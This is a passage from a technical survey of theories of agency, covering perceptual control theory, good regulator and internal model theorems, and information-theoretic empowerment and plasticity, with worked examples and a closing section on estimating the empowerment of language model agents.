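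Perceptual control theory, William Powers's version of the account, holds that a system varies its behaviour to control what it senses. A driver in gusty wind, for example, constantly moves the steering wheel to keep the view of the road ahead almost the same. Someone who recorded only the driver's hands would see movements that mostly reflect changes in the wind.

The theory arranges control loops in levels. A higher loop acts by setting the reference value of a lower one. Powers mentioned a helmsman who keeps the compass several degrees east of the intended course because he remembers that magnetic north lies west of true north. One loop controls the ship's true course and sets the compass reading that a lower loop has to maintain. This arrangement explains how a person can have one goal for the sake of another, but not where the highest reference values come from, since no higher loop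 sets them.

Powers's approach makes numerical predictions. Suppose a rat gets a pellet of food after every n presses of a lever, and keeps its supply at 2 pellets a minute. If the experimenter gives it some pellets free, the rat should press at a rate of

n × (2 − free pellets per minute).

A rat that makes 20 presses a minute when each pellet requires 10 presses gets two pellets a minute, which gives its reference value. The other predictions follow from that value. If each pellet requires 20 presses, the rat should make 40 presses a minute. If each pellet requires 10 presses and the rat also gets one free pellet a minute, it should slow down to 10 presses a minute, and with two free pellets a minute it should stop. Powers noted that animals do work faster when each pellet requires more presses, and that they press less when food is free.

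The reference value is hidden, so an observer needs a way to find out what a system controls. In Powers's test, the observer guesses the controlled quantity, disturbs it, and works out how much it should vary if the system's actions were unrelated to the disturbance. If it varies much less than that, the actions are cancelling the disturbance. The observer then stops the system from sensing the quantity, and control should break down.

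Powers expressed the result as a stability factor,

S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance).

Suppose the system's actions and the disturbance each have a variance of 100. If they were unrelated, the quantity they both affect would have a variance of 200. If its variance is only 4, then S is 1 − √50, or about −6. An uncontrolled quantity has an S near zero.

In one experiment, people watched four short bars of light on a screen. Each bar drifted up and down under its own random disturbance, which the person could not see. One handle moved all four bars by equal amounts, two in one direction and two in the other. Powers asked each person to pick one bar and hold it steady. In experiments of this sort, S was typically between −4 and −9 for the controlled bar, meaning it moved only a fifth to a tenth as much as it otherwise would have. For the other bars, S was between −1 and 1 in short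 runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs. When Powers covered the chosen bar with cardboard, the person lost control of it, but covering the other three had no effect.

The handle's position normally had a correlation above 0.99 with the invisible disturbance (the two moved in opposite directions) and below 0.1 with the bar, although people could detect the disturbance only through the bar. A researcher who used correlation to find the cause of the handle's movements would have ruled out the bar, the one thing people were responding to. The bar's small remaining movements, about 2% of the screen's full scale, must have carried all the information about the disturbance. Powers's data suggested that the handle responded to the accumulated error, in which case one could learn little about the handle's position from the bar's present position.

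Powers took such results as a general warning that a close match between stimulus and response need not reveal a law of the nervous system. When a bird turns its head to follow an insect, the turn matches the insect's movement almost perfectly. Any good controller would produce this match, because the geometry alone fixes how far the head must turn to keep the image still. To show this with people, Powers changed how the handle affected the bar. The participants' hand movements changed as the new connection required, and most of them noticed nothing.

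Powers reported typical results from practised people and did not give the number of participants. People can also hardly perform his task without using feedback. The experiments show that an observer can use the test to identify a person's goal, when there is one and the person succeeds in achieving it. They do not show how much of behaviour works this way, and Powers cautioned against assuming that all of it does.

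### Taylor's objections and the missing goal

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised the original 1943 definitions one after another. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, remarking that there was little if anything in the 1943 paper to which Taylor did not object. *Philosophy of Science* printed both pieces and a rejoinder by Taylor in a single 1950 issue.

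Taylor pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a motionless object behaves whenever the things around it move. He was right, but this flaw in the definition does little harm. A rock in a stream supplies no energy, so the first division puts it in the passive class.

Taylor had deeper doubts about the 1943 paper's definition of a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a "definite correlation" with something else. He complained that the paper never explained "correlation", which in its ordinary sense covers almost any relation between two things. A falling stone ends up in a definite relation to the ground, so the ground could be its goal. He suspected that nobody could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly bringing in human purposes.

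Rosenblueth and Wiener objected that Taylor had offered no conception of purpose himself, which they thought weakened his criticisms. Taylor admitted the omission but denied that it weakened his case. He was right, since one can show that a definition fails without having a better one. Powers's test is a stronger reply to Taylor. By this test, the falling stone controls nothing, because it does not oppose a push. A marble in a bowl does return when pushed, but it has no sensor to cover, so it fails the other half of the test. For systems that have sensors and succeed in keeping something steady, an observer can therefore identify the goal by experiment, without asking what anyone intended.

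Searches for things that aren't there are harder to explain on this view. Someone may hunt through the house for keys that are at the office, or an expedition may set out for a city that never existed. The expedition plainly has a purpose. But in the 1943 account, a goal is a relation to some object and feedback consists of signals from it, and a city that never existed can't emit signals or get any closer.

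Powers's version does better here because the reference value is a present state of the searcher. The person searching at home has a standard for what counts as having found the keys and compares what they see with it, which they can do even if there are no keys in the house. This version also explains how a torpedo can follow a decoy, since the torpedo controls the signals at its sensors, and those signals are real.

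But this reply has two gaps. First, while the keys are missing, the error is the same in every room, so it can keep the person looking but can't direct the search. Something else has to do that, such as a memory of where the keys usually are. Second, the test can't always distinguish someone who tries to control a quantity and fails from someone who never tried. The quantity may vary as much in either case, leaving S near zero. To tell the two apart, an observer has to find the reference value inside the system, which means giving up the 1943 method of studying only behaviour.

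Writers also disagree about whose goal it is. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes the 1943 account as an "artifact model" that explains the purposes of living things by analogy with machines. He sides with critics who held that a goal has to originate in an agent and belong to it. Powers could agree about organisms, since he located their reference values inside them. The objection stands for the torpedo, because its designers chose what it would seek, and feedback doesn't change that.

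### Five levels of authority

Some recent machines can change much more than a torpedo can. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) defines agency as the authority to change parts of the control system while it is running. It distinguishes this from autonomy, the ability to act without outside intervention under a fixed rule. By these definitions, a torpedo that steers by a fixed rule is fully autonomous but has no agency. The homeostat has some agency because it changes its own settings.

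They grade agency in five levels. Each level includes the powers of those below it.

| Level | What the controller may change while running | New source of instability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Delays in sensing and computing |
| 2 | Its settings and its memory | Adapting too fast |
| 3 | Which controller or tool it uses, from a fixed list | Switching too often |
| 4 | How its parts connect to each other | Reconnecting them too often |
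| 5 | Its objectives and overall design | Revising them too fast |

The higher levels also add delays. While a system reasons, calls a tool or reconsiders its plan, the information it will act on gets older, as it did for the wall-finding robot with the delayed sensor.

Switching between controllers can make a system unstable even when every controller on the list is stable. Each controller reduces its own measure of how far the system is from settling, and a state that is nearly settled by one measure can be much less so by another. In Eslami and Yu's simulation, the measure shrinks at a rate of 0.609 per second between switches, and each switch can multiply it by as much as 2.2. If the system switches every second, the measure falls by a factor of 1.84 between switches and may then rise by a factor of 2.2, so it can grow without limit. If the system switches every two seconds, the measure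 falls by a factor of 3.38 between switches and shrinks overall. The break-even interval is about 1.3 seconds, close to the interval at which the simulated system became unstable, around 1.2 or 1.35 seconds (the paper gives both figures).

All these sources of instability draw on the same margin. For a system that adapts, switches and suffers delays, Eslami and Yu prove that it is stable if

γ − Lρ − βτ − (ln ν)/T > 0.

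Here γ is the rate at which the system settles when left alone, ρ the speed of adaptation, τ the total delay and T the average time between switches. The factor ν is the largest jump at a switch, and L and β measure how sensitive the system is to adaptation and to delay. With slow adaptation, a delay of 0.03 seconds and 4 seconds between switches, the margin is 0.609 − 0.120 − 0.075 − 0.197 = 0.217, and the simulated system settled. With fast adaptation, a delay of 0.2 seconds and switches every 0.4 seconds, the margin is −4.662, and the system diverged.

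In practice, a designer who lets a controller adapt faster has to make it switch less often or respond sooner. The simulations are weak evidence for the exact trade-off, because the unstable run combined faster adaptation, more frequent switching and slower response. In the equations Eslami and Yu print, the adapting setting responds to the plant but has no effect on it, so switching and delay alone must have caused the instability. The stability condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system with a negative margin may still be stable. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish when a large language model makes the decisions.

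The analysis of the full system adds similar costs for reconnecting parts and for revising objectives. A level 5 controller can revise its objectives, which no torpedo or homeostat can do. But it does so by a rule that turns its information into new objectives, and the designers fix the range of permitted designs in advance. The difficulty with Powers's highest loop therefore recurs one step further up. The proof guarantees both that the plant settles down and that the objectives converge to a fixed value, so it does not cover a machine that kept revising its goals indefinitely, even for good reasons.

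## The view that a good controller models what it controls

The gun director of the 1940s aimed ahead of an aircraft, so its designers had to build in some information about how aircraft fly. A thermostat seems to work without any comparable information. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik described the nervous system as a calculating machine that models external events, but this was a hypothesis about brains. According to the second account of agency, any system can pursue a goal well only if it models what it controls. Several theorems support versions of this claim, but the word "model" means very different things in them.

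### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to show that a good regulator has to model the system it regulates. If so, an engineer who starts by modelling the traffic around an airport would know the work was not wasted, and a neurophysiologist would know to look for a model in the brain.

In their theorem, a system's state S and a regulator's response R together determine an outcome Z. The regulator is successful if the entropy of Z is as low as possible. In the example below, the heater has two identical elements, and the entries are room temperatures.

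| Weather | Off | Left element | Right element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Cold | 18 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose that mild and cold days are equally common. The heater stays off on mild days, and the left element comes on for half of the cold days. The room is at 20 degrees three-quarters of the time and at 18 degrees otherwise, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.81 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy. If the element comes on every cold day, the room is always at 20 degrees and the entropy falls to zero.

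The proof generalises this step. Suppose a regulator keeps the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, but in some state its responses lead to two different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy further, which is a contradiction. In any given state, therefore, all of an optimal regulator's responses lead to the same outcome.

An optimal regulator can act randomly only where the choice doesn't affect the outcome. A regulator that tosses a coin on cold days to choose between the left and right heating elements still keeps the room at 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby removed the coin as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response to each state, so its response is a function of the state, R = h(S). They called this regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's "as seen through a mapping".

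### Why the title says more than the theorem

The title of the 1970 paper says "every", but the regulator with the coin is just as successful, and its actions are not a function of the state. Conant and Ashby acknowledged this and concluded that all optimal regulators that are not models are needlessly complex.

Being a function of the state is also a very weak condition. If the room were so well insulated that it stayed at 20 degrees in any weather, the simplest optimal regulator would leave the heater off every day. "Always off" is a constant function of the weather, so this regulator counts as a model even though its response shares no mutual information with the weather.

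The proof also assumes that the regulator can choose a separate response for each state of the system, which amounts to perfect information. A thermostat that senses only the room's temperature can't do this, because different kinds of weather may produce the same reading. Conant and Ashby called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since the regulator can correct an error only after it occurs. In their example of a better method, a cow in an icy wind begins to produce heat as soon as its skin senses the cold, before its blood has cooled. They maintained that the theorem covers both kinds of regulator, but it fits the cow much better than the thermostat.

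In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematical paper. People still assume that the theorem proves what the title claims. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that the mind is a computation, grants "entirely" that regulation requires an internal model, which is more than Conant and Ashby proved, and denies only that such a model is enough for consciousness.

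### How limited memory can force a model

Wentworth's first repair drops the assumption of perfect information. The regulator receives some evidence, such as a weather forecast, and must maximize expected value. Its best response depends only on the posterior distribution, meaning the probabilities of the system's possible states given the evidence. If two forecasts imply the same chance of a cold day, the simplest optimal regulator responds to them the same way.

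*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves the same result for regulators that minimise entropy. This case is harder because the best response to one forecast depends on the responses to the others. For example, if a room is always at 18 degrees after one forecast and always at 22 after another, its temperature is fully predictable from the forecast but still varies overall.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that both results are only about behaviour. A heater that looked up the setting for each forecast in a printed list could behave optimally without calculating any probabilities.

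Wentworth split the information into two rounds to show that something inside the regulator must be a model. The regulator receives evidence and stores some of it before it receives its task. For example, a heating controller might receive one of four forecasts in the evening and the price of fuel the next morning. The price determines how likely a cold day must be for heating to be worthwhile.

| Forecast | Chance of a cold day | Heat if the threshold is 50%? | Heat if the threshold is 75%? |
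|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 60% | Yes | No |
| D | 20% | No | No |

If the threshold is always 50%, the controller needs to store only "yes" or "no". If it may be either 50% or 75%, the controller has to distinguish C from A and B. It never needs to distinguish A from B, so the smallest possible memory treats them as the same and has three possible contents, one for each probability in the table. The controller now stores only the chance of a cold day, in some code.

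In Wentworth's general result, the contents of the regulator's memory correspond exactly to the posterior if four conditions hold. The regulator must make optimal decisions, receive information before it knows the task, and store as little as it can without losing optimality. The tasks must also be varied enough that any two different posteriors require different decisions in at least one task.

This is a real model, but the conditions are demanding. A controller with plenty of memory could keep the forecast itself. The stored probabilities also describe only the system's state. They need not include how the system would respond to actions, which the controller's fixed rules may already account for.

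### The internal model principle

The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a separate theorem in the mid-1970s. Wonham (2018) states it informally in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, saying that a good controller incorporates a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track. The same is true of disturbances it has to cancel.

The simplest case is the draughty room that loses one degree at every step. A controller that corrects a fraction K of the error each time always leaves the room 1/K degrees below its target.

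The controller now also keeps a running total and adds a quarter of the error to it at each step. The heat it supplies is the total plus K times the error. The table starts with K = 1 and the room steady at one degree too cold.

| Step | Error | Running total | Heat supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
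| 5 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 1.08 |

The error shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches 1, the number of degrees the draught removes per step. The controller can then supply one degree per step even when there is no error. If the draught removed two degrees per step, the total would settle at 2. Once the error is zero, the total and the draught both follow the rule that the next value equals the present one, and this shared rule is the internal model.

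The controller models one kind of signal, and the model fails for other kinds. If the draught grew by 0.1 degrees at every step, the running total would have to grow just as fast, which it can do only if the room stays 0.4 degrees too cold. To remove that error, the controller would need a second running total that adds up the first. For a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, it needs an oscillator with the same period. The principle does not require a copy of the room in any of these cases.

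Perfect regulation alone does not imply a model. As Sontag (2003), in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, observed, a system whose output is zero whatever its input regulates perfectly and contains no model of the input. Wonham's general version therefore adds several assumptions:

- The whole system must reach the target from any starting point, and the error must vanish completely.
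- The outside world must influence the controller only through the error, so that the controller runs by itself while it is on target.
- The sequence of the controller's states must be enough to work out the state of the outside process.

The last assumption is milder than it looks. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory essay on the Alignment Forum, suggests treating it as a matter of labelling, because if the difference between two outside states never affects the controller, they can be counted as one. Wonham also proves that the controller must use error feedback if perfect regulation has to survive small changes in the system.

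The demand for perfection is often hard to meet in practice. Engineers call the running total integral control, and Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, consider it the clearest success of the theory. Most industrial controllers rely on it, and it needs no calibration because it works for a constant disturbance of any size. More complicated signals require an exact replica of the process that generates them, which Sepulchre and colleagues consider unrealistic. For example, an oscillator with a period of 24 hours can't perfectly cancel a disturbance with a period of 25 hours.

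Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, question two of the assumptions behind a closely related version. The first is that the controller runs by itself while it is on target. But a controller that holds a room within a range of temperatures has to keep reacting to random disturbances. The second is that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system, which they find hard to justify. Without the second assumption, they can still prove that the controller has a model, but it is a model of the whole system, including the controller itself.

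### From internal models to beliefs

In cognitive science, "model" usually means something different. Many researchers describe the brain as holding probabilities about hidden states of the world and using Bayes' rule to update them on new evidence. Baltieri and colleagues connected the two meanings by replacing probabilities with sets of possibilities.

For example, a heating timer might switch on or off every six hours, so that it is on in the morning and the evening. Someone who could see only that the timer was on would know that it was morning or evening. Six hours later, the timer would be off, and it would be afternoon or night. An observer can therefore treat each position of the timer as a belief about the time of day, and these beliefs change just as the time of day does.

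Baltieri and colleagues prove that every model in the sense of the internal model principle can be interpreted as a very limited kind of Bayesian reasoning, limited because the beliefs never respond to observations. The beliefs that go with different controller states also never overlap, whereas a person's beliefs on two occasions often do.

### The theorem of Virgo and colleagues

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops most of these assumptions. An observer chooses a good set, the combinations of controller state and environment state that count as success. Success may concern the environment, such as the temperature of a room, or the agent itself, such as an animal's body temperature. A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the combined system never leaves once inside. A controller is a good regulator if a regulating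 set exists.

In a simple example, a thermostat turns a heater on or off in a room that is either cool or warm. If the heater is on, the room is warm at the next step, and if it is off, the room is cool. The thermostat then reads the new temperature and turns the heater on if the room is cool or off if it is warm.

| Present state | Next state |
|---|---|
| On, cool | Off, warm |
| Off, warm | On, cool |
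| On, warm | Off, warm |
| Off, cool | On, cool |

Suppose the observer wants the heater to be on when the room is cool and off when it is warm. The good set is then the first two rows. Each of these states leads to the other, so they also form a regulating set.

The observer can now use the regulating set to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. In this set, the heater is on only when the room is cool, so when the heater is on, the observer attributes to the thermostat the belief that the room is cool. Likewise, when the heater is off, the observer attributes the belief that the room is warm. These beliefs update correctly. If the room is cool and the heater is on, the room must be warm at the next step. The thermometer then reads "warm" and the thermostat switches the heater off, so the attributed belief changes to the room being warm.

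An observer can attribute beliefs and goals to any good regulator. Virgo and colleagues require that, after each action and reading, the agent's new belief include every environment state that is still possible. This requirement is met because each combined state in the regulating set leads to another state in the set. The agent also always believes that its goal is met, because the regulating set lies inside the good set. Conversely, whenever an observer can attribute beliefs and goals that fit together in this way, a regulating set exists.

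The beliefs depend heavily on what the observer chooses. Suppose an observer counts all four combinations as good. All four then form a regulating set, and in either state the thermostat is said to believe that the room may be cool or warm. The thermometer reading doesn't change this belief, because the definition allows an agent to forget what it has learned. But the first two rows are still a regulating set, so the same observer could use them to attribute the informative beliefs instead, and nothing in the thermostat determines which set to use.

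Virgo and colleagues discuss a doorstop, which has only one state and achieves its goal by staying where it is. Under the theorem, the doorstop counts as having a belief, but one that never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Because they allow trivial models, they can account for the many simple robots and simulated creatures that succeed with no apparent model. For the same reason, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

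The theorem is general because it assumes little. Its proof mostly restates the regulating set in terms of belief, so it adds no information about what goes on inside the controller. It also covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance.

### Regulation as compression

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) treats a model as information shared by a regulator and its world. A well-regulated room produces a monotonous temperature record, which a short program can print. The length of the shortest program that prints a record is the record's algorithmic complexity. Ruffini measures the regulator's success by the gap Δ, the complexity of the record with the regulator off minus its complexity with the regulator on.

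Ruffini treats the world and the regulator as programs as well. The regulator contains a model of the world if having the regulator's program makes it possible to describe the world more briefly. The number of bits saved is the shared information M. The theorem considers all the pairs of world and regulator that could have produced the observed record, and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. The probability of any particular pair is then at most

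C × 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. If the gap is 30 bits and the pair shares 10, its probability is at most about a millionth of C.

Ruffini concludes that when the gap is large, the regulator and the world are very unlikely overall to share little information. This doesn't follow from the bound on single pairs, because many improbable pairs can have a high total probability. For example, suppose a machine plays back a thousand random bits unless someone holds down its off switch, and a regulator does nothing except hold down the switch. The gap is roughly a thousand bits, but a regulator this short can share only a few bits with anything. Each machine of this kind is extremely improbable, but there are 2^1000 of them, one for every pattern of bits.

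Algorithmic complexity also can't be computed exactly. Ruffini suggests compressing the two records with an ordinary file compressor and comparing the compressed lengths. This can show how much simpler a regulator makes the record but, as the off switch illustrates, not that the regulator has a model.

### Being a model, having one and being describable as having one

These theories disagree about whether even a simple on/off thermostat contains a model. *From Maps to Metabolism* says it contains a model of the room's temperature. Under the internal model principle it has no model, since it keeps no running total of the error and the temperature never settles exactly at the reference value. Ruffini says it has a highly compressed model, because its rule reflects the fact that heating warms the room. Virgo and colleagues say the answer depends on the observer.

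Separating three claims removes much of the disagreement. A system *is* a model if its states correspond to those of something else, as the timer's positions correspond to times of day. Conant and Ashby used this sense, and the internal model principle is a stricter version of it. A system *has* a model if part of it carries information about how things are and the rest of the system uses that information, as in Wentworth's theorem. A system is *describable as having* a model if an observer can consistently attribute beliefs to it, which is all that Virgo and colleagues prove. They use the phrase "has a model", but say that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system.

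One way to tell whether a system has a model is to change the part that supposedly carries the information. Suppose the controller with the running total has settled, with no error and a total of 1, and someone resets the total to 3. The controller will heat the room as if the draught took three degrees, and at the next step the room will be two degrees too warm. The errors will then bring the total back to 1. The total therefore acts as the controller's information about the draught, whereas the doorstop has no part that could be changed in this way.

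By this test, the controller has a model consisting of one number, which it uses for a single task, whereas the memory in Wentworth's theorem has to work for any of several tasks.

If agency requires a model, a machine presumably must actually have one, not merely be describable as having one, since even a doorstop can be described that way. Success at a single task does not prove that a controller has a model, because a regulator that holds down the off switch can succeed without one. To find out whether a machine has a model, an investigator has to look inside it or give it many different tasks, which is how some researchers have tried to recover world models from trained agents.

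## The view that agency is influence over what happens next

The feedback account starts from a system's goal, and the model account starts from the information the system uses to reach a goal. A third account sets both aside and starts from the effect of the system's actions on later events, which it measures using information theory.

Most of this work relies on a quantity called empowerment. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a standard that a robot or an animal could use to choose between situations without needing a new goal for every task. They noticed that sugar helps a bacterium, high rank helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person for much the same reason, since each brings more options. Their advice to such an agent was "everything else being equal, keep your options open". They offered empowerment as a guide to behaviour, and others later used it to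 define what an agent is.

### Counting options in bits

Empowerment is the most information an agent's actions can carry about what it will later observe. In symbols it is

max I(A;S),

where A is a sequence of actions, S is the sensor reading that follows it, and the maximum runs over every way of choosing the actions. It is therefore the capacity of a channel that starts at the agent's actions and ends at its own sensors.

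*Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), illustrates the concept with an agent on a grid of squares. The agent observes its own position, and at each step it can move to one of the four neighbouring squares or stay put. Nothing in this world is random, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares the agent can reach. In the open, it can reach five squares in one step, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three squares, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

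Over five steps the agent can choose among 3,125 sequences of actions, but many of them end on the same square. With no walls nearby it can reach 61 squares, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. For a maze of ten by ten squares, Salge and colleagues report five-step values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 reachable squares from the most cramped position and 46 from the best. Looking further ahead is not always more informative. Without inner walls, the agent could get from any square of this grid to any other within 18 steps, so its 18-step empowerment would be log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere and would not distinguish a corner from the middle.

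Counting the possible outcomes is not enough when they are uncertain. Suppose a room is warm one step after its heater is on and cool one step after it is off, except that a draught or sunshine reverses this 11% of the time. The channel from the heater's setting to the thermometer then has an 11% error rate, so the one-step empowerment is about half a bit.

Only influence that the agent can observe counts toward its empowerment. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect of this, the ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see the neuron firing. On a grid with a box that the agent can push, an agent that sees the box has more empowerment near it, because different routes to the same square can leave the box in different places. If the agent can't see the box, being near it adds no empowerment.

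Empowerment also measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. An agent that stays on one open square forever still has 2.32 bits of empowerment.

### Influence in both directions

The 2005 definition assumes open-loop control, in which the whole sequence of actions is fixed in advance. Under closed-loop control, mutual information can misrepresent the agent's influence because it is the same in both directions.

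Suppose a screen shows the result of a fair coin toss at each of ten steps. An agent starts with a fixed action, then repeats whatever the screen last showed. Its ten actions share nine bits of mutual information with the ten observations, although the agent has no effect on the coin.

Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions. From actions to observations it is

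I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the steps and the bar means "given". At each step, the formula measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation to someone who already has all the earlier ones. The copying agent's actions reveal nothing about the next toss, so every term is zero. In the other direction, each toss settles the following action, which gives nine bits over the ten steps.

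Massey and a co-author later proved that the two directions always add up to the mutual information:

I(A;O) = I(A→O) + I(O→A).

For the copying agent this is 9 = 0 + 9, where the second term counts only the observations that come before each action. In a 2011 thesis, Philippe Capdepuy used directed information to define empowerment for agents with feedback. Empowerment in this sense is the largest flow from actions to observations that any agent could achieve in the given environment.

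### Plasticity as the mirror of empowerment

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) named the opposite flow plasticity and defined it as the directed information from an agent's observations to its actions. If the agent might face several environments, its plasticity is the largest value it reaches in any of them. They also generalised the formula to any stretch of observations and any stretch of actions, so one can measure an agent's plasticity late in its life as well as from the start.

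The dancers on a music box have zero plasticity, while a gun director has some. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers usually use "plasticity" to mean a capacity to learn. A thermostat with a fixed rule never learns, but it has plasticity in the new sense because its actions depend on its readings. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring instead how observations affect an agent's memory or its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions).

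In their framework, an agent is a rule that maps the history so far to the next action, possibly with some randomness. An environment is a rule that maps the history so far to the next observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns either into the other. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, for instance, Bob observes Alice's moves, and the influence of those moves on Bob's play is both Alice's empowerment and Bob's plasticity.

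Massey's sum also limits how much of both an agent can have, because the mutual information between actions and observations cannot exceed the uncertainty in either. Over the same n steps,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × log₂ k,

where k is the number of possible actions or of possible observations, whichever is smaller. (The formula printed in the paper uses one step fewer. That would allow zero bits for a single step, although one press of a working light switch already conveys one bit.)

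Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room the lever does nothing, and a hidden coin toss decides whether the light is on. In the rightmost room the lever controls the light completely. As the mouse moves right, it gains control over the light and learns less from it.

Despite the trade-off, an agent far below the limit can increase both its plasticity and its empowerment at once. An agent can also observe during one period and act during another. The limit applies only to information that actually passes between one agent and one environment. Empowerment as a capacity describes what some other agent might have done in the same place, so it can be high even when the present agent's plasticity is also high.

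In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) worked out how an agent would behave if it maximised only plasticity. In a world with two states and two actions, the agent reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a possible 1, and zero empowerment. In a larger world, it could choose between a room where its moves worked as intended and one where every move landed it on a random square. It chose the random room, where it had the most unpredictable observations to respond to, so high plasticity alone does not show that an agent is learning anything useful.

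### Whether both quantities make an agent

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. By this criterion, a music box is not an agent because it has no plasticity, and neither is a rain gauge, because its readings have no effect on the rain.

A thermostat is a harder case. The table shows how much information flows at each step after the first, under three rules for the heater, in the room where a draught or sunshine reverses the heater's effect 11% of the time.

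| Rule for the heater | Empowerment (bits) | Plasticity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| On after a cool reading, off after a warm one | 0 | 0.50 |
| A coin toss at every step | 0.50 | 0 |
| The first rule, broken at random 11% of the time | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The first rule describes an ordinary thermostat and gives zero empowerment. The earlier readings determine the thermostat's action, so the action adds no information about the next temperature. The coin toss does add information, but it ignores the readings. Only the faulty thermostat in the third row has both quantities above zero, so the test classifies it as an agent and the working thermostat as a non-agent.

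The same holds for any agent that follows a fixed rule without randomness, however sophisticated the rule. In the small world of Lucas and Precup, the agent that maximised empowerment chose between its actions with equal probability in one state and at odds of two to one in the other. Abel and colleagues discuss the corresponding result for plasticity, which is zero for every agent in an environment without randomness. They defend this result by arguing that such an environment could not have turned out differently, so the agent had nothing to respond to. They add that measuring the effect on an agent's memory would help, because an agent that forgets old observations may find even a fixed environment unpredictable.

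The working thermostat passes the test if empowerment is again defined as a capacity. No rule for the heater could achieve more than half a bit per step in this room, so the thermostat has half a bit of each quantity. But the empowerment figure is then the same for every rule, including one that leaves the heater on forever, so it describes only the connection between the heater and the room, not the thermostat.

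Whichever version one uses, the room counts as an agent whenever the thermostat does. The thermostat's plasticity is the room's empowerment, and the room's plasticity is the thermostat's empowerment, so if both are above zero for one, they are above zero for the other. A river and its sandbanks, which continually reshape each other, would also be two agents.

Abel and colleagues leave a full analysis of their suggestion to later work, and they might accept the room as an agent. Most people would not, but the test gives them no reason to treat it differently from the system it interacts with. The test shows that two systems influence each other, which is reasonable to require of an agent and its surroundings. It cannot identify which of them is the agent. The four-part checklist of agency also requires a goal and a boundary, and the choice of boundary may depend on how an observer describes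 the system.

### Estimating influence from text

Empowerment may still be a useful measurement even if it doesn't define agency. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) applied it to language models that run in a loop, act through tools such as a web browser and receive the results as text. To test such agents, people usually have to write tasks and define success. Song and colleagues proposed that empowerment could indicate an agent's general ability without a list of goals.

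Their version measures how much an agent's choice of action reveals about the state of its environment a random number of steps later, given the present state. This is averaged over the states the agent visits. So it captures the influence of the choices the agent actually makes, rather than the capacity that Klyubin and colleagues defined. An agent that always did the same thing in the same state would score zero, however skilful it was. The experiments avoid this by giving the agents many goals, so that an agent's action in a given state varies with its goal.

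Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a link between empowerment and ability. They assume that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it chooses sequences of actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward. Under these assumptions, the square root of the agent's empowerment is at most a constant times its average reward (minus a penalty for deliberate choices), so high empowerment guarantees a certain level of success. Rewards are rarely spread evenly in real tasks, so the link needs testing.

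The simplest way to estimate empowerment is to count how often each action leads to each later state. This fails with text because two sentences can describe the same state in different words, and counting treats them as two states. Song and colleagues' program, EELMA, addresses this by using a pretrained text encoder to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. It then trains by picking the observation that actually followed out of a set that also includes observations from other runs.

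The program does this once with only the present observation and once with the agent's action as well. If the action makes the right answer easier to find, it carries information about the future. The average improvement in the matching score is the estimate of empowerment.

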